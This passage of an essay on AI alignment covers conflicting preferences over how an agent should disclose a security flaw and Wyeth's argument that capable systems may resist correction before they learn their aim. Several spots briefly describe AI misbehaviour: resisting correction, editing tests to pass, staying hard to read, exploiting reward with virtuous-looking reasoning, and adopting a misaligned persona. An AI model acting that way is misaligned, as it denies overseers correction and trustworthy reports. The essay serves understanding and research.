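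| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Tell the employer | Warn customers | Publish |
| Customer | Warn customers | Publish | Tell the employer |
| Security researcher | Publish | Tell the employer | Warn customers |

Two of the three people would rather the agent tell the employer than warn customers, two would rather it warn customers than publish, and two would rather it publish than tell the employer. Whatever the agent does, a majority would prefer something else. An agent that knew all three rankings would still need a rule for combining them, such as obeying its owner. More information about the three doesn't supply that rule, because they may disagree about the rule as well.

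The usual reply is that making a system pursue any chosen aim is a technical problem that comes before choosing one. Producing diamond, for example, is an easy aim to define, because diamond is carbon with its atoms in a particular arrangement. Defining success raises no moral question, but developers would still have to train a highly capable system to pursue diamond itself, not a proxy that had matched diamond in training. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* makes a similar argument about future agents that learn mainly by reinforcement. It claims that nobody knows, even in outline, how to make them follow commands or care about human welfare.

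Some goals also need very little agreement. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he is asking only for a significant chance that anyone survives. People with opposed politics can support that, and they would all want a system to stop when they told it to.

The reply shows that much technical work can go ahead while people argue about aims, but the argument is no less important. A method that could give a system any aim would work equally well for aims that most people reject, and the stronger the method, the more would depend on who used it. *alignment is infinite* separates the two kinds of question by size. Its "big" alignment problem is to make things go well as thinking keeps improving, which may have no end. Its "small" problems include creating one system smarter than humanity that is fine to create. General tools might solve a small problem like that, but the big one would remain.

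### Do all approaches fail for the same reason?

Even within the technical part, there may be several problems. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the risks in the papers they reviewed into eight types. That doesn't settle the matter, because different failures can have one cause, and Cole Wyeth (2026), in *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, argues that they do. Wyeth is a doctoral student advised by Marcus Hutter, whose measure of intelligence the capabilities comparison drew on. The argument has four steps:

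1. Nobody can write down the aim exactly. A machine that serves a particular person needs a definition of that person, and "whoever is using this terminal" would let the machine seize the terminal and become its own master.
2. The machine therefore has to learn the aim, much as programs learn to recognise cats. But learned programs are fragile, and one trained on indoor phone pictures may fail on a drone.
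3. What people want varies far more with circumstances than what cats look like. To learn it, the machine has to act and observe the results, which it can do well only if it is already competent.
4. Developers usually cope with fragile learning by finding errors and correcting them. A sufficiently competent machine can interfere with the corrections.

The machine may therefore be able to resist correction before it has finished learning what to aim at. Copying a person's brain into a computer would avoid this, because the copy would have the person's preferences from the start. But Wyeth thinks the technology is at least decades behind AI.

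If this obstacle really is common to every approach, it should explain why each one fails. Wyeth's own reasons are more varied:

| Approach | Why Wyeth doubts it | Is interference with correction the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the aim mathematically | Every attempt so far seems to get the definition wrong | No |
| Training a system only to predict | It is probably safer, but much less useful | No |
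| Reading a system's thoughts | A misaligned system benefits from being hard to read | Yes |
| Rewarding good reasoning as well as good results | The system may learn thoughts that look virtuous but exploit the reward | Partly |

The approaches share the premise that a mistake becomes much worse once nobody can correct it. This happens when a system has the wrong aim and can also stop people from correcting it. Fixing one of these faults would help, but it wouldn't fix the other. A coding agent that always accepted correction might still edit its tests until someone noticed. An agent with exactly the right aim would do no harm by protecting that aim from change.

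The third step is also open to doubt. A reader of Wyeth's post pointed out that language models can already identify a person from a description in ordinary words, without a formula. If Millidge is right, they also learn much of what people value from text before they can interfere with anything. According to another comment, reinforcement learning may then shift the meaning of those words towards whatever earns reward. In trading experiments by Baines and colleagues, a small share of contrary examples could outweigh what a model had learned from documents, which fits that warning.

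Other work points to separate difficulties. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, an earlier proposal for training a system to imitate a person, Wyeth named a different main obstacle, keeping the system from having to predict the world beyond that person. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* distinguishes the risk that a system trained purely to predict becomes an agent from the risk that a model adopts a misaligned persona. Its author has lowered his estimate of the first risk from 5–10% to 1–5%, but describes misaligned personas as the main problem of this kind that developers have met in practice. A model can adopt a misaligned persona without being able to resist its developers, as GPT-4o did after training on bad car advice.

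Wyeth admits that the argument should be more technical and would ideally state the trade-off between competence and safety as an equation. The argument also leaves some hope for safe reinforcement learning, because agents can be cautious about actions they haven't tried. There is still a large disagreement about how much reinforcement learning future AI will involve. Wyeth knows of no way to build superintelligence without rewarding systems for success on long and varied tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that optimising a single objective over a long period tends to produce misalignment, but they expect agents built that way to be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended settings. Agents can now complete long tasks, which makes it harder to rely on their being ineffective, although developers don't train those agents on only one objective.

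### Which failures general tools could prevent

The call for general tools applies once someone has chosen an aim and the system has enough information to pursue it. Engineering tools that worked across situations would stop the coding agent from exploiting its tests, even in ways nobody had listed, and from resisting correction. These two problems may need different tools, since Wyeth's argument doesn't reduce them to one. An analysis tool that worked across situations would reveal an agent that only appeared to have the right aim. For combined agents, it would have to examine the whole system.

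No general alignment tool could tell a phishing email from a marketing email with the same text, or make Uber's managers review their operators' behaviour. It could make the agent that found the security flaw follow whatever disclosure rule its developers chose, but the manager, the customer and the researcher would still have to argue about what that rule should be.
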